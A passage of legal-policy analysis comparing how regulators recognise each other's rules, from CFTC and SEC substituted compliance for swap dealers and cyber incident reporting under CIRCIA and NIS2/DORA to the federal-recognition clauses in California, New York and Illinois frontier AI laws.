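Industry commenters thought the CFTC's demand for access to data was excessive. Deutsche Bank argued that comparability should depend only on the foreign rules, not on whether the CFTC could see the data. The Japanese Bankers Association saw no need for access when neither party was American. The CFTC kept the condition because it wanted a complete picture of the risks its registered dealers were taking, including those from foreign trades, which can cause a dealer to fail as easily as American ones.

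The CFTC refused to recognize any foreign rules for large trader reporting. The reports express each commodity swap as an equivalent number of US futures contracts, so officials can spot a trader building a dominant position across both markets. Even with full access to a foreign database, the agency would probably have had to do the conversion itself, which could have slowed its surveillance.

As with swap data, a state that accepts an AI incident report made to another government gains little unless its own officials can read the report in time to act.

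### The industry's objections and O'Malia's dissent

Most commenters supported the division but wanted to reclassify particular duties. Several banks and trade associations said that reporting to repositories should be transaction-level, because dealers report one swap at a time. Credit Suisse added that treating repository reports and real-time public reports differently would complicate matters. Many firms had built one data feed for both. The CFTC kept the two in separate categories but let firms publish trades they did not have to publish, so that they could keep using a single feed.

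Others objected to Category A. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade group, wanted the CFTC to treat real-time reporting and trade execution like the business conduct standards and drop them when both parties were foreign. J.P. Morgan argued that these rules promote price competition and do not reduce risk. Senator Carl Levin wanted the rules to cover all swaps by foreign affiliates of American financial institutions, arguing that reporting discourages complex, opaque trades. The CFTC left both duties in Category A, saying they promote financial stability as well as transparency.

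Société Générale and Sumitomo wanted the CFTC to treat duties such as portfolio reconciliation as entity-level. Sumitomo argued that these duties have no logical link to particular trades, since a dealer would carry them out daily for each counterparty. Société Générale said that they depend on a bank's back-office systems, and that applying US confirmation rules only to American customers would be extremely difficult technically. The CFTC accepted that firm-wide treatment might be more efficient, but said that transaction-level treatment gave it more room to defer to foreign regulators. A regulator's attempt to reduce the demands on firms can therefore leave them with systems that are harder to run.

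The treatment of guarantees drew the most elaborate criticism. Citi warned that American companies might have to stop guaranteeing their foreign subsidiaries, which would then need more capital and staff of their own. ISDA argued that the guarantee and the US rules concern different risks. The Chicago parent in the example has to pay if its Irish insurer defaults, while US rules on the German bank mainly protect the insurer against the bank's failure. The CFTC answered that the Category A duties also make it less likely that anyone will call on the guarantee. This is convincing for clearing and margin, which limit how far losses can build up, but less so for publishing prices, which benefits the parent only indirectly.

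The European Securities and Markets Authority called the CFTC's approach limited because it went "chapter by chapter" instead of accepting a regime as a whole. The European Commission complained of unequal treatment, since EU firms trading with Americans would always face US law, while American firms trading with Europeans could escape EU law if the EU found the US regime equivalent. The CFTC said it would look at outcomes and not demand identical rules. It added that countries were introducing their swaps reforms piece by piece, so comparing individual requirements let it recognise the parts that were ready.

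Some American groups thought the CFTC had conceded too much. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, opposed substituted compliance for any swap with a US counterparty. Others asked the agency to examine whether foreign regulators enforced their rules, a concern close to Verdier's about supervision that outsiders cannot observe. The CFTC did list the foreign regulator's compliance programme and its power to enforce among the factors it would consider.

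The commissioners approved the guidance three to one. Scott O'Malia, who voted against it, argued that Congress had written the "direct and significant" test to limit the CFTC, and that the agency had used it to expand its authority without ever defining the test. He noted that the CFTC had acknowledged in the guidance that clearing and margin could count as entity-level, but had not explained why it classified them otherwise or why it grouped them with trade execution and public reporting, which raise less systemic risk.

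O'Malia also questioned the rule on swap data, which let the German bank use a European repository for its trade with the Dutch insurer but not for its trade with the Chicago insurer. If the CFTC had direct access to that repository, it could presumably see both trades there. The CFTC cited its strong supervisory interest in swaps with American counterparties. That explains why it wanted the data, but not why it wanted them in a US repository. A better argument is that data scattered across foreign databases may be hard to combine, but this applies to both trades.

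His remaining objections were procedural. By issuing guidance, the CFTC avoided formal rulemaking and the cost-benefit analysis that goes with it, although firms could hardly ignore the guidance. He also attacked the staff's decision on "essentially identical" EU rules. "It boggles the mind", he wrote, that a single division could settle such a major issue in a letter with no input from the commissioners. The letter also had no end date, whereas the guidance called for a review of each comparability determination within four years. FX Markets' *CFTC cross-border rules slammed as 'rushed'* reports that lawyers had similar complaints about haste and found the new rules confusing and unclear.

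### From categories to actual recognition

The guidance only made duties eligible for recognition. A foreign regulator, a dealer or a trade association still had to apply for it, and a successful application would benefit every eligible firm in that jurisdiction. The CFTC planned to compare foreign law with its own in 13 areas. That number matches the full list of 15 duties minus large trader reporting and business conduct, for which the CFTC did not generally offer substituted compliance.

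The CFTC could also recognise a foreign rule and add requirements of its own. If a country required banks to keep general records of their financial business but had no specific rule on swaps, the CFTC might accept the regime and specify the swap records that dealers must keep. It might also ask for summary risk reports to check that the foreign rules were working. It expected to sign an agreement with the foreign regulator on sharing information and visiting firms. Even when it recognised a foreign rule, the CFTC kept its power to examine and punish registered dealers and its right to see their books.

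The first determinations, in December 2013, covered entity-level duties in six jurisdictions (Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland) but transaction-level duties only in the EU and Japan. A Swiss or Australian dealer could therefore follow home rules for parts of its internal organisation but had to follow US rules on individual trades wherever those rules applied.

### How the 2020 rule regrouped the duties

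The CFTC made part of this scheme binding in its *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020). According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Cross-Border Swaps Rule* (2020), the commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two on 23 July 2020. It took effect on 13 November, and firms had until September 2021 to comply. The rule addressed O'Malia's procedural complaint, but only for the duties it covers. Shearman & Sterling's *Modifications to Cross Border Application* (2020) notes that the rule supersedes the 2013 guidance on those issues and creates a formal process for comparability determinations.

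The rule replaced the old labels with three groups:

| Duty | Place in the 2013 guidance | Place since the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer, risk management, swap records | Mostly First Category | Group A |
| Antitrust considerations | None | Group A |
| Relationship documentation, reconciliation and compression, confirmation, daily trading records | Category A | Group B |
| Business conduct towards customers | Category B | Group C |
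| Segregation of margin at the counterparty's request | Category A | Group C |
| Clearing, trade execution, real-time public reporting | Category A | Still under the 2013 guidance |
| Repository reporting, large trader reporting | Second Category | Still under the 2013 guidance |
| Margin for uncleared swaps | Category A | A separate rule of 2016 |
| Capital | First Category | A separate rule with its own comparability process |

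Group A duties still concern the whole firm, and a foreign dealer can meet them by following comparable home rules, whoever its counterparty is. Group B duties cover the paperwork for individual trades. A foreign dealer can use substituted compliance for these duties when its counterparty is foreign, and some trades between foreign parties are exempt. Group C duties generally do not apply to trades with foreign counterparties outside the United States.

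These duties therefore apply to the German bank much as they did in 2013. It can run its risk management under home rules for all three trades. Its documentation follows US rules for the Chicago insurer and can follow comparable EU rules for the Irish subsidiary, while the Dutch trade is largely exempt. The US business conduct standards protect only the Chicago insurer.

The old Category A changed the most. Four of its eight duties went into Group B, and margin segregation moved to Group C because it is a right that customers can choose to use. Clearing, trade execution and public reporting remained under the 2013 guidance, as did swap data reporting, the duty on which the CFTC had been most cautious. When the agency later recognised some foreign capital rules, it required firms to send copies of certain notices to US regulators.

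Under the 2020 rule, a firm's foreign regulation also helps determine whether it must register at all. The CFTC's *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert* describes a new class of firm, the "significant risk subsidiary". These are large foreign subsidiaries that deal in swaps abroad and belong to large American companies. A subsidiary is in the class only if its home country lacks comparable capital and margin requirements and the Federal Reserve does not supervise its parent group. It must then register once it passes the thresholds that apply to American firms. Comparable home rules can therefore keep a subsidiary out of the class before the CFTC considers whether to recognise them for a particular duty.

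Both dissenting commissioners thought the new rule deferred too much to foreign regimes. Skadden (2020) reports that Dan Berkovitz criticised it for weakening the standards for substituted compliance, among other things. Rostin Behnam said that its "broad deference" opened "a gaping hole in the federal regulatory structure". Seven years earlier, O'Malia had made the opposite criticism, that the CFTC was claiming too much power over foreign trades.

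### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Because the 2020 rule replaced only part of the guidance, dealers had to work with several definitions of the same terms. Baker McKenzie (2025) lists three overlapping texts: the 2013 guidance, the 2016 margin rule and the 2020 rule. The 2013 definition of "US person", which Mondaq describes as expansive, included certain majority American-owned investment funds that the 2020 definition leaves out. A dealer could therefore have to treat such a fund as American for repository reporting and as foreign for confirmation.

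In December 2025 three CFTC divisions issued a letter, number 25-42, that lets firms use the 2020 definitions of "US person" and "guarantee" across all the swaps rules, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Grants Relief on Cross-Border "U.S. Person" Definition for Swap Dealers*. ISDA and two other trade groups had asked for the change, saying that overlapping definitions made dealers repeatedly ask counterparties for new statements about their status.

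The letter changes who counts as American, and therefore which column of the first table applies to a trade. It does not make any new duty eligible for recognition. It is a no-action letter, in which staff say they will not recommend enforcement against firms that rely on it. O'Malia had criticised this method in 2013, and the CFTC was still using it to correct the scheme's boundaries.

A broader change may follow. In June 2026 the CFTC and the SEC, which regulates swaps based on securities, asked for public comment on ways to allow "alternative compliance". Their *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of 'Swap' and 'Security-Based Swap'* (2026) set a deadline of 24 August and did not itself change any dealer's duties.

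## When reports of events are recognised: financial notices and cyber incidents

The CFTC would not let dealers report swaps under foreign rules unless it had direct access to the data. Reports of trouble raise the same problem, but regulators have less time to respond. If a London dealer runs short of capital on a Monday and tells only British officials, American officials cannot act on Tuesday, even if the two countries' rules closely agree.

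A recognising authority can get such a report directly from the firm or from the authority that received it first. The two US derivatives regulators have required firms to write to them, while US and EU cybersecurity law relies mainly on authorities passing reports to each other. The route affects how much work recognition saves the firm and how likely the report is to reach the recognising authority.

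### British notices copied to the SEC

The SEC has its own substituted compliance scheme for foreign dealers in swaps based on securities. The SEC (2021) adopted an order for British dealers on 30 July 2021, after the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applied for one.

Under the SEC's ordinary rule, a dealer without a banking supervisor must notify the agency if its capital falls below the minimum. It must also give notice within 24 hours of certain "early warning" events, which suggest it may be heading for financial difficulty. Other notices cover out-of-date books, material weaknesses and missed deposits into an account that protects customers.

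Recognition lets a British dealer meet most of these duties by giving the notices that UK law requires, so it does not have to write separate ones to American specifications. It must still send the SEC a copy of each notice at the same time, with the name of someone who can answer questions about it.

Firms must send the SEC a copy of each notice at the same time as they notify British regulators, so British deadlines determine when the SEC is notified, even if its own rule would have required earlier notice.

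The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, asked the SEC to require copies only of notices about record-keeping breaches or capital deficiencies. It pointed out that the British rules cited in the order cover far more than the American one. Principle 11 of the FCA's rulebook, for example, requires a firm to disclose anything about itself that the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. Under SIFMA's proposal, a dealer with a banking supervisor would have to copy a notice of a record-keeping breach to the SEC only if the breach concerned its security-based swap business.

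The SEC refused because the change would have reduced the range of notices it received. A British dealer may therefore have to tell the SEC about events that an American dealer would not have to report. SIFMA had a reasonable point, since officials who receive many irrelevant notices may overlook an important one. But its proposal would have made dealers decide which British notices the SEC should see, often in the middle of a crisis. Sending the SEC a copy of every notice is simpler and leaves that decision to the regulator.

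The order also limits how far notices can be separated from other duties, by tying each notice to the duty it helps to monitor. A notice that a firm has broken a rule makes little sense unless the firm is subject to that rule. A dealer can rely on British notices about low capital only if it also uses substituted compliance for capital. If it keeps some of its records under SEC rules, it must follow the SEC's notice rule when it fails to keep those records. Notices about missed deposits into the customer account remain under US rules, because the SEC does not offer substituted compliance for the account.

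Substituted compliance leaves the American duty in force, so a dealer that fails to give a required British notice can face SEC enforcement. Before adopting the order, the SEC signed a memorandum of understanding with the FCA and the Bank of England on supervision and enforcement. The FCA also had to assure the SEC that no British law would stop it from promptly seeing a dealer's books or inspecting its offices. The SEC can therefore investigate a worrying notice itself. Patel reports in *SEC Acts on Substituted Compliance for German, French, UK, and Spanish SBSDs* that the SEC later amended its British order, so some of the 2021 terms may have changed.

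### The CFTC's separate deadlines

The CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2024) took a stricter approach. It covers swap dealers in Britain supervised by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England responsible for banks and major investment firms. Six such dealers had registered with the CFTC. The commissioners approved the order unanimously, along with similar ones for Japan, Mexico, and France and Germany. Together the four orders made 15 dealers eligible for substituted compliance.

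The CFTC accepted British rules on how much capital a dealer must hold, but found British rules on notices less satisfactory. UK dealers must keep a buffer of capital above the basic minimum. A dealer that breaches the buffer has five business days to notify the PRA, and must send a plan for restoring its capital.

The CFTC first proposed that the dealer send it a copy of that notice within 24 hours of filing it with the PRA, so the CFTC might have waited five business days and then another day to learn of a breach. The final order requires the dealer to notify the CFTC within 24 hours of the breach itself, so the CFTC may learn of the problem before the PRA does.

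British law also did not explicitly require dealers to report some events that the CFTC wanted to know about, including out-of-date books, a drop in capital since the last report, and large failures to exchange margin. The CFTC wrote its own notice requirements for these events. Dealers must send every notice to both the CFTC and the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body.

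| Event | Deadline for telling the CFTC |
|---|---|
| The PRA informs the dealer that it has broken UK capital or financial reporting rules | 24 hours |
| The dealer's highest-quality capital falls below $20 million | 24 hours |
| The dealer breaches its capital buffer | 24 hours |
| The PRA requires more capital or liquidity, or restricts the dealer's business | 24 hours |
| The dealer has too little capital and debt available to absorb losses if it fails | 24 hours |
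| The dealer's excess capital falls by 30% or more since its last report | Two business days |
| The dealer fails to make financial records or keep them current | 24 hours |
| Missed margin payments exceed 25% of minimum capital for one counterparty or group, or 50% in total | 24 hours |

The 30% test replaced a CFTC proposal to require a notice whenever a dealer's capital fell below 120% of the basic UK requirement and the buffer combined. The basic requirement is 8% of the dealer's risk exposure and the buffer adds at least 2.5%, which put the proposed threshold at 12.6%. The three trade associations that had applied for the order, including SIFMA and ISDA, thought this was too high and suggested 120% of the basic requirement alone, or 9.6%.

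The CFTC conceded that its threshold would have been tougher than the one for other dealers. It substituted a test it already used in the United States, which requires a dealer to give notice when its capital above the minimum has fallen by 30% since its last report. Suppose a dealer reports capital of 20%, which is 12 percentage points above the 8% minimum. It must give notice if its capital drops by 3.6 points, to 16.4%. Such a dealer is still well capitalised, but it may be losing money quickly.

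The associations also wanted the 24 hours for out-of-date books to start when the dealer knew of the lapse. The CFTC kept its wording, explaining that dealers need controls that check whether their records are current. If the duty depended only on actual knowledge, a dealer that never checked its books could avoid giving notice.

The CFTC gave up one notice, which a dealer must normally send it two business days before the dealer's owners withdraw more than 30% of excess capital. British law has no equivalent requirement, and the CFTC did not add one because the dealer's regular financial reports would show the withdrawal and the PRA was already monitoring the dealer's capital.

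The CFTC had a practical reason to want notices directly from dealers. When it issued the order in July 2024, it had a supervisory agreement with the FCA, but its staff were still negotiating one with the PRA. The staff could question dealers directly, but until they had an agreement, they might not be able to exchange or discuss confidential information about those dealers with the PRA. The CFTC therefore could not count on the PRA to pass on warnings.

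The CFTC officially found the British notice rules comparable after taking its own conditions into account, and the finding depends heavily on those conditions. A dealer can follow British rules on how much capital to hold but must follow largely American ones on when to report trouble. The dealer must also tell the CFTC about material changes to the British rules, including proposed ones. The associations had asked to leave out proposals, but the CFTC kept them in because it wanted time to reconsider its finding before a change took effect.

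### The US exception for duplicate cyber reports

An American company that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it to several federal agencies. For a utility, each agency can have its own deadline and definition. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, written by a consultant to utilities, describes a GAO panel that heard complaints about this again in 2026.

In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, the Department of Homeland Security (2023) counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. The number is still growing. In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, Starks (2026) describes forthcoming rules that will require federal contractors holding certain sensitive information to report breaches within 72 hours.

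The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) adds a central reporting duty to these. Once the duty takes effect, companies in critical sectors such as energy and water will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Under the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, a company must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It must then send updates until it has resolved the incident.

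Congress added an exception to limit duplication. A company need not report to CISA if it meets three conditions:

1. A law, regulation or contract already requires it to report "substantially similar information" to another federal agency.
2. That report is due within a "substantially similar timeframe".
3. CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a mechanism for sharing reports.

The information condition could exclude some quick reports. Reports to CISA must describe, where applicable, the affected systems, the attackers' methods, the weaknesses they exploited and the company's defences at the time. Federal banking regulators require notice of serious computer incidents within 36 hours, sooner than CIRCIA does, but they do not prescribe its contents, and a bank can give it by telephone. Such a call would give CISA early warning but probably not substantially similar information.

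A report sent through another agency can reach CISA late even if the contractor meets that agency's deadline. Suppose a contractor reports a breach to another agency after 72 hours, the last moment allowed. A companion section of CIRCIA generally gives the agency up to 24 hours to forward it. CISA could then receive the report after 96 hours, a day later than if the contractor had reported directly. Under the Act, sharing agreements must therefore ensure that reports arrive within CISA's own deadlines. The other agency must either set a shorter deadline or forward reports almost at once.

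A company cannot decide for itself that two rules are similar enough. The exception applies only once the agreement and the sharing mechanism exist. If two agencies never reach an agreement, companies covered by both must report to both, even if the rules are identical. This protects CISA from recognising reports it will never see, but it makes companies depend on negotiations they have no part in.

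The exception also applies separately to later reports, so if another agency asks only for an initial notice, the company must still send its updates to CISA. CISA can also contact a company about a report that another agency passed on, because the first account of an incident often leaves questions open. The SEC wants a named contact for the same reason.

Unlike substituted compliance, CIRCIA's exception removes the duty altogether. As worded, it covers a company that is *required* to report elsewhere, whether or not the company has done so. A company that ignored the other agency's rule could be punished under that rule but might argue that it had no duty to report to CISA. CISA's proposed regulations would prevent this by giving relief only to companies that make the other report.

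The exception also covers only reports to federal agencies, so a report to a state or foreign government does not count. It can excuse a company only from reporting to CISA. A bank must still report to its own regulator, because CIRCIA leaves other agencies' cybersecurity powers unchanged. Those agencies would have to change their own rules to offer a similar exception.

### The CIRCIA rule in late 2026

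No company can use the exception yet, because CIRCIA's reporting duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the agency sought further views in February 2026. A funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security then delayed its meetings until June, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

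CISA also missed the September target. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October and that it was still pending on 10 November. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and companies can do so voluntarily.

The government has not released the text of the final rule. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal requirements. In October the law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted that it was still unclear how far CISA had changed the proposal in response. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will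 harmonize incident reporting* (2026). That suggests the administration takes the problem seriously, but the exception will depend on the agreements individual agencies reach with CISA.

Agencies may also need to collect information in compatible forms. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed incident report form that describes attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. CISA says this will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. It has not said whether companies will use the form under CIRCIA. If they do, reports that reach CISA through agencies with simpler forms may be harder to compare with the rest, a concern the CFTC also had about swap data.

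### The EU's separate test for incident notification

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, sets general cybersecurity duties for sectors such as energy, transport and health. Organisations must manage their security risks and notify a national authority or incident response team of significant incidents. Some also fall under EU laws specific to their sector, and Article 4 determines when those laws apply instead.

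Article 4 of NIS2 sets separate tests for risk management and incident notification. A sector's risk-management rules replace those in NIS2 if they are at least equivalent in effect. Its notification rules must meet the same standard, and the sectoral law must also give the NIS2 authorities immediate access to the notifications, automatically and directly where appropriate.

A sectoral law could therefore meet the test for risk management but fail it for notification because the sector's supervisors do not share the reports. Good security protects a hospital whichever authority supervises it, but a national response team cannot warn other hospitals about an attack it does not know about. The CFTC draws a similar distinction between risk management and swap data.

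Access matters more to the NIS2 authorities because the directive's provisions on supervising and enforcing a duty also stop applying when a sectoral law replaces that duty. The SEC and the CFTC, by contrast, can still punish a dealer that breaks the foreign rule.

The European Commission issued guidelines on Article 4 in September 2023. They explain how to compare the substance of two notification regimes, including which incidents firms must report, what the notices must contain and when they are due. They also identify the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation covering banks, insurers and other financial firms, as the main law that qualifies. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025.

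The two timetables are similar but not the same:

| Stage | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident | Within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first notification |
| Final report | Within one month of the fuller report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report |

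A bank may have to send its first notification sooner than NIS2 would require. But if it takes the full 24 hours to send it, its second report could arrive 96 hours after it learned of the incident, a day later than NIS2 would allow. EU law allows this difference because it requires equivalent effect, not identical deadlines.

A bank reports to its financial supervisor, which must then pass the details to the NIS2 authorities "in a timely manner", a looser standard than the immediate access that Article 4 demands. DORA still counts as a sector-specific law for the purposes of Article 4, because DORA itself provides that it does. In practice, though, whether the response team hears in time depends on each country's arrangements. DORA also allows member states to make financial firms send their reports directly to the NIS2 authorities, which makes delivery more certain but reduces the saving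 to the firm.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports from many sectors, as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. A firm would submit its information once, and the system would route it to the authorities entitled to it under NIS2, DORA, data protection law and certain other acts. The plan needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

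A shared portal is an alternative to recognition. Each authority receives the report that its own law requires, so none has to accept another's rule in place of its own. The firm saves time on filing, but it must still work out whether the incident meets each law's definition and when each report is due. The portal would save much more time if legislators also aligned those definitions and deadlines.

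### Whether the reports arrive

All four arrangements require the recognising authority to receive the report promptly. They differ on who must deliver it and what the authority can do afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who informs the recognising authority | When | Powers it keeps over the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC order for Britain | The dealer, by copy | At the same time as the British authorities | Inspection and enforcement |
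| CFTC order for Britain | The dealer, by separate notice | Usually within 24 hours of the event | Inspection and enforcement |
| CIRCIA exception | The other federal agency | In time for CISA's own deadline | CISA can contact the company |
| NIS2, for banks under DORA | The financial supervisor | Immediately under NIS2, "in a timely manner" under DORA | None under NIS2 for the replaced duty |

Direct copies are the safer method. They add little work once a firm has written its report, and they do not depend on another agency's staff or confidentiality rules. New York's frontier AI law also relies on copies from the developer. But a firm may forget to send a copy, or may decide that an incident did not need reporting at all. In the second case, passing reports between authorities would not help either, because neither would have received one.

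Sharing between authorities saves the firm more effort but adds a step that the firm cannot control. A company might report on time and never learn that the authority it reported to failed to pass the report on. CIRCIA reduces this risk by allowing the exception only once a sharing mechanism exists. EU law gave DORA its special status before sharing was in place and left the authorities to make it work.

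There is little evidence so far about how well they do so. CIRCIA provides none, because its exception has yet to operate. The CFTC's position with the PRA in 2024 shows that two experienced regulators can recognise each other's competence and still lack an agreement to discuss a particular firm. Many EU countries were slow to put NIS2 into national law. In May 2025, four months after banks began reporting under DORA, the Commission formally warned 19 member states that they had not reported doing so in full. Some financial supervisors may therefore have had to share reports with authorities whose powers were not yet settled.

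The FDA can count the European inspection reports it has used in place of its own visits. The corresponding measures for incident reports would be the share that reached the second authority and how many hours they took to arrive.

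## What the California, New York and Illinois AI laws recognise

California and New York let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that state officials have designated, but the developer must still publish a safety framework under state law. Illinois will recognise a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits, but a developer that follows such a rule may be exempt from more state duties than in California or New York. None of the three states accepts the law of another state or a foreign country, so a developer that has to report an incident in all three must report it to each state separately.

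### The three clauses compared

California's clause is section 22757.13(h)–(j) of its Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. New York's is section 1422(8)–(10) of its General Business Law, found in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Illinois's is section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Section 17 has the same wording in the signed Act as in the engrossed bill, the version the Senate passed.

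| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Office of Emergency Services | The state office that receives incident reports | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, after consulting the Attorney General |
| Is designation optional? | Yes, by regulation | Yes, by regulation | No; the agency "shall" designate on its website |
| Test for incident reporting | Substantially equivalent to the state's rule, or stricter | Same | Same |
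| Other tests | The federal rule is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk | Same | It is intended to do so in ways substantially equivalent to the Act, and it requires audits substantially equivalent to the Act's, or stricter |
| What the developer is deemed to comply with | The section on incident reporting | The subdivision on incident reports | "this Act", to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard |
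| Copies to the state | Not required | Required, at the same time as the federal report | Not required |
| How recognition ends | The developer withdraws, or the office revokes its regulation, as it must if the tests are no longer met | Same | The developer withdraws; the agency must update its guidance if the tests are no longer met |
| Failing the federal standard | Violates state law | Violates state law | Violates state law |

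In all three states, a developer opts in to the clause by declaring that it will follow the federal rule. Opting in carries a risk, because a state can designate a federal rule stricter than its own. Suppose California designated a rule that required reports within 48 hours. A developer that had opted in and reported on the fifth day would violate California law, even though California's ordinary deadline was still ten days away. A cautious developer might therefore prefer to keep filing with the state, and would then get no benefit from the clause.

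The clauses also cover federal guidance documents, which are usually not binding. If a developer opted to follow designated guidance, the state could punish it for not complying, even where the federal government could not. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that federal policy has favoured voluntary measures led by industry, so guidance may be more likely than a new statute to be designated.

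Under California's clause, the federal rule does not have to require any report to the state, and the developer does not have to send the state a copy. The SEC and the CFTC took care to avoid this weakness in their orders for British dealers. California's Office of Emergency Services might learn of an incident only if a federal agency chose to pass the report on. From 2027 the office must also produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which would leave out any that were never reported to it.

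New York's clause is almost identical to California's, but adds that a developer relying on a federal rule must send the state its federal incident reports when it sends them to federal authorities. British dealers must likewise send the SEC copies of the reports they make to British regulators. Illinois sets the strictest conditions for recognition but does not require developers to send it copies.

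New York also limited its clause more carefully. California recognises federal rules for the whole of its section on incident reporting. New York's equivalent section also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Its clause therefore refers only to subdivision three, which covers incident reports, and a developer that followed a federal reporting rule would still have to send the summaries. The same is true in California, which puts that duty in a different section.

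The clauses are not careful enough about urgent incident reports. All three states require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, a designated federal rule could replace this duty too. If that rule sent every report to one federal department, it might be fast enough but still fail to alert the local officials who could act. Before designating a rule, state officials would need to check who receives urgent warnings as well as how quickly.

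### The cumulative test in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 now has a cumulative test, under which a state recognises a federal rule only if it matches every listed category of duty. In the first Senate amendment, the clause was much like California's. The agency could adopt rules designating a federal law on incident reporting, and a developer that followed that law would comply with "this Section", meaning the section on incident reports.

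The second Senate amendment, also published by the Illinois General Assembly, introduced the current section 17. It made designation mandatory, replaced "this Section" with "this Act" and added the condition on audits. It also tightened the condition on catastrophic risk, so that a federal rule must address the risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act.

The Illinois version is harder to satisfy but gives officials less discretion. The Illinois agency apparently could not refuse to designate a federal rule that met every test, whereas California's office could. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe this kind of trade-off between prior conditions and automatic recognition. The Illinois agency can designate only a rule that meets all the conditions, and none does yet, so its duty has no practical effect for now.

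The condition on catastrophic risk probably makes safety frameworks part of the test. Section 17 does not mention them, but the Act deals with catastrophic risk largely by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A federal law that required only incident reports would be hard to describe as dealing with the risk in a substantially equivalent way. If so, Illinois will recognise a federal reporting duty only if federal law also imposes something like a framework duty, and could not accept federal incident reports while keeping frameworks entirely under its own law.

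The audit condition in section 17 is also odd because, read literally, it could require a federal audit to cover something that Illinois does not directly audit itself. Under the condition, a federal law must require audits of both a developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. Illinois's own annual audit covers compliance with section 10, which deals with frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in section 15. Illinois's auditor would look at incidents mainly because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

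The test is sensible in purpose, because a federal law should do most of what the Illinois Act does if following it can excuse a developer from much of the Act. The first amendment addressed the same concern more simply by limiting both the comparison and the relief to incident reports. The EU's NIS2 directive also tests incident notification separately.

The second amendment may also have created a problem with withdrawal. In California, recognition ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the state revokes the designation. The first Illinois amendment also ended recognition in both cases, but section 17 mentions only the developer's withdrawal. If Congress weakened a designated law, the agency would have to update the guidance on its website, but a developer might argue, as it could not have under the earlier wording, that it remained compliant until it chose to withdraw. A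 court would probably reject this, since the clause refers to a "designated" federal law and the law would no longer be designated.

Penalties raise a smaller difficulty. In the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large developers and only for listed failures. The list includes failing to report an incident as section 15 requires, but not failing to meet a designated federal standard. It is therefore unclear whether the state could fine a developer that violated the Act by missing a short federal deadline but met the Illinois one.

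### How far "in compliance with this Act" reaches

A developer that meets a designated federal standard is "deemed in compliance with this Act to the extent" that it meets that standard. The Act imposes duties that a federal law might lack. Large developers must file an annual disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's administrative costs. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and must not retaliate against employees who report dangers.

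Thompson Coburn reads the clause broadly, summarising it to mean that compliance with a substantially equivalent federal law satisfies Illinois law. The grammar gives this reading some support, because "to the extent" applies to the developer's performance, so a developer that fully meets the federal standard would fully comply with the Act. The drafting history also supports it, since the Senate deliberately replaced "this Section" with "this Act".

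On a narrower reading, the developer is excused only from duties that have a counterpart in the federal law. If the federal law required incident reports, risk assessments and audits but did not protect whistleblowers, the Illinois protections would still apply.

The narrower reading makes better sense of the clause as a whole. Before designating a federal law, the agency has to compare incident reporting, the treatment of catastrophic risk and audits, but it does not have to compare protections for employees. It would be strange if a developer could retaliate against a whistleblower because a federal law that did not mention the subject had a good audit rule. It would be just as strange if the designation removed the disclosure statement and the fee, which exist so that Illinois knows which companies it regulates and can pay for regulating them.

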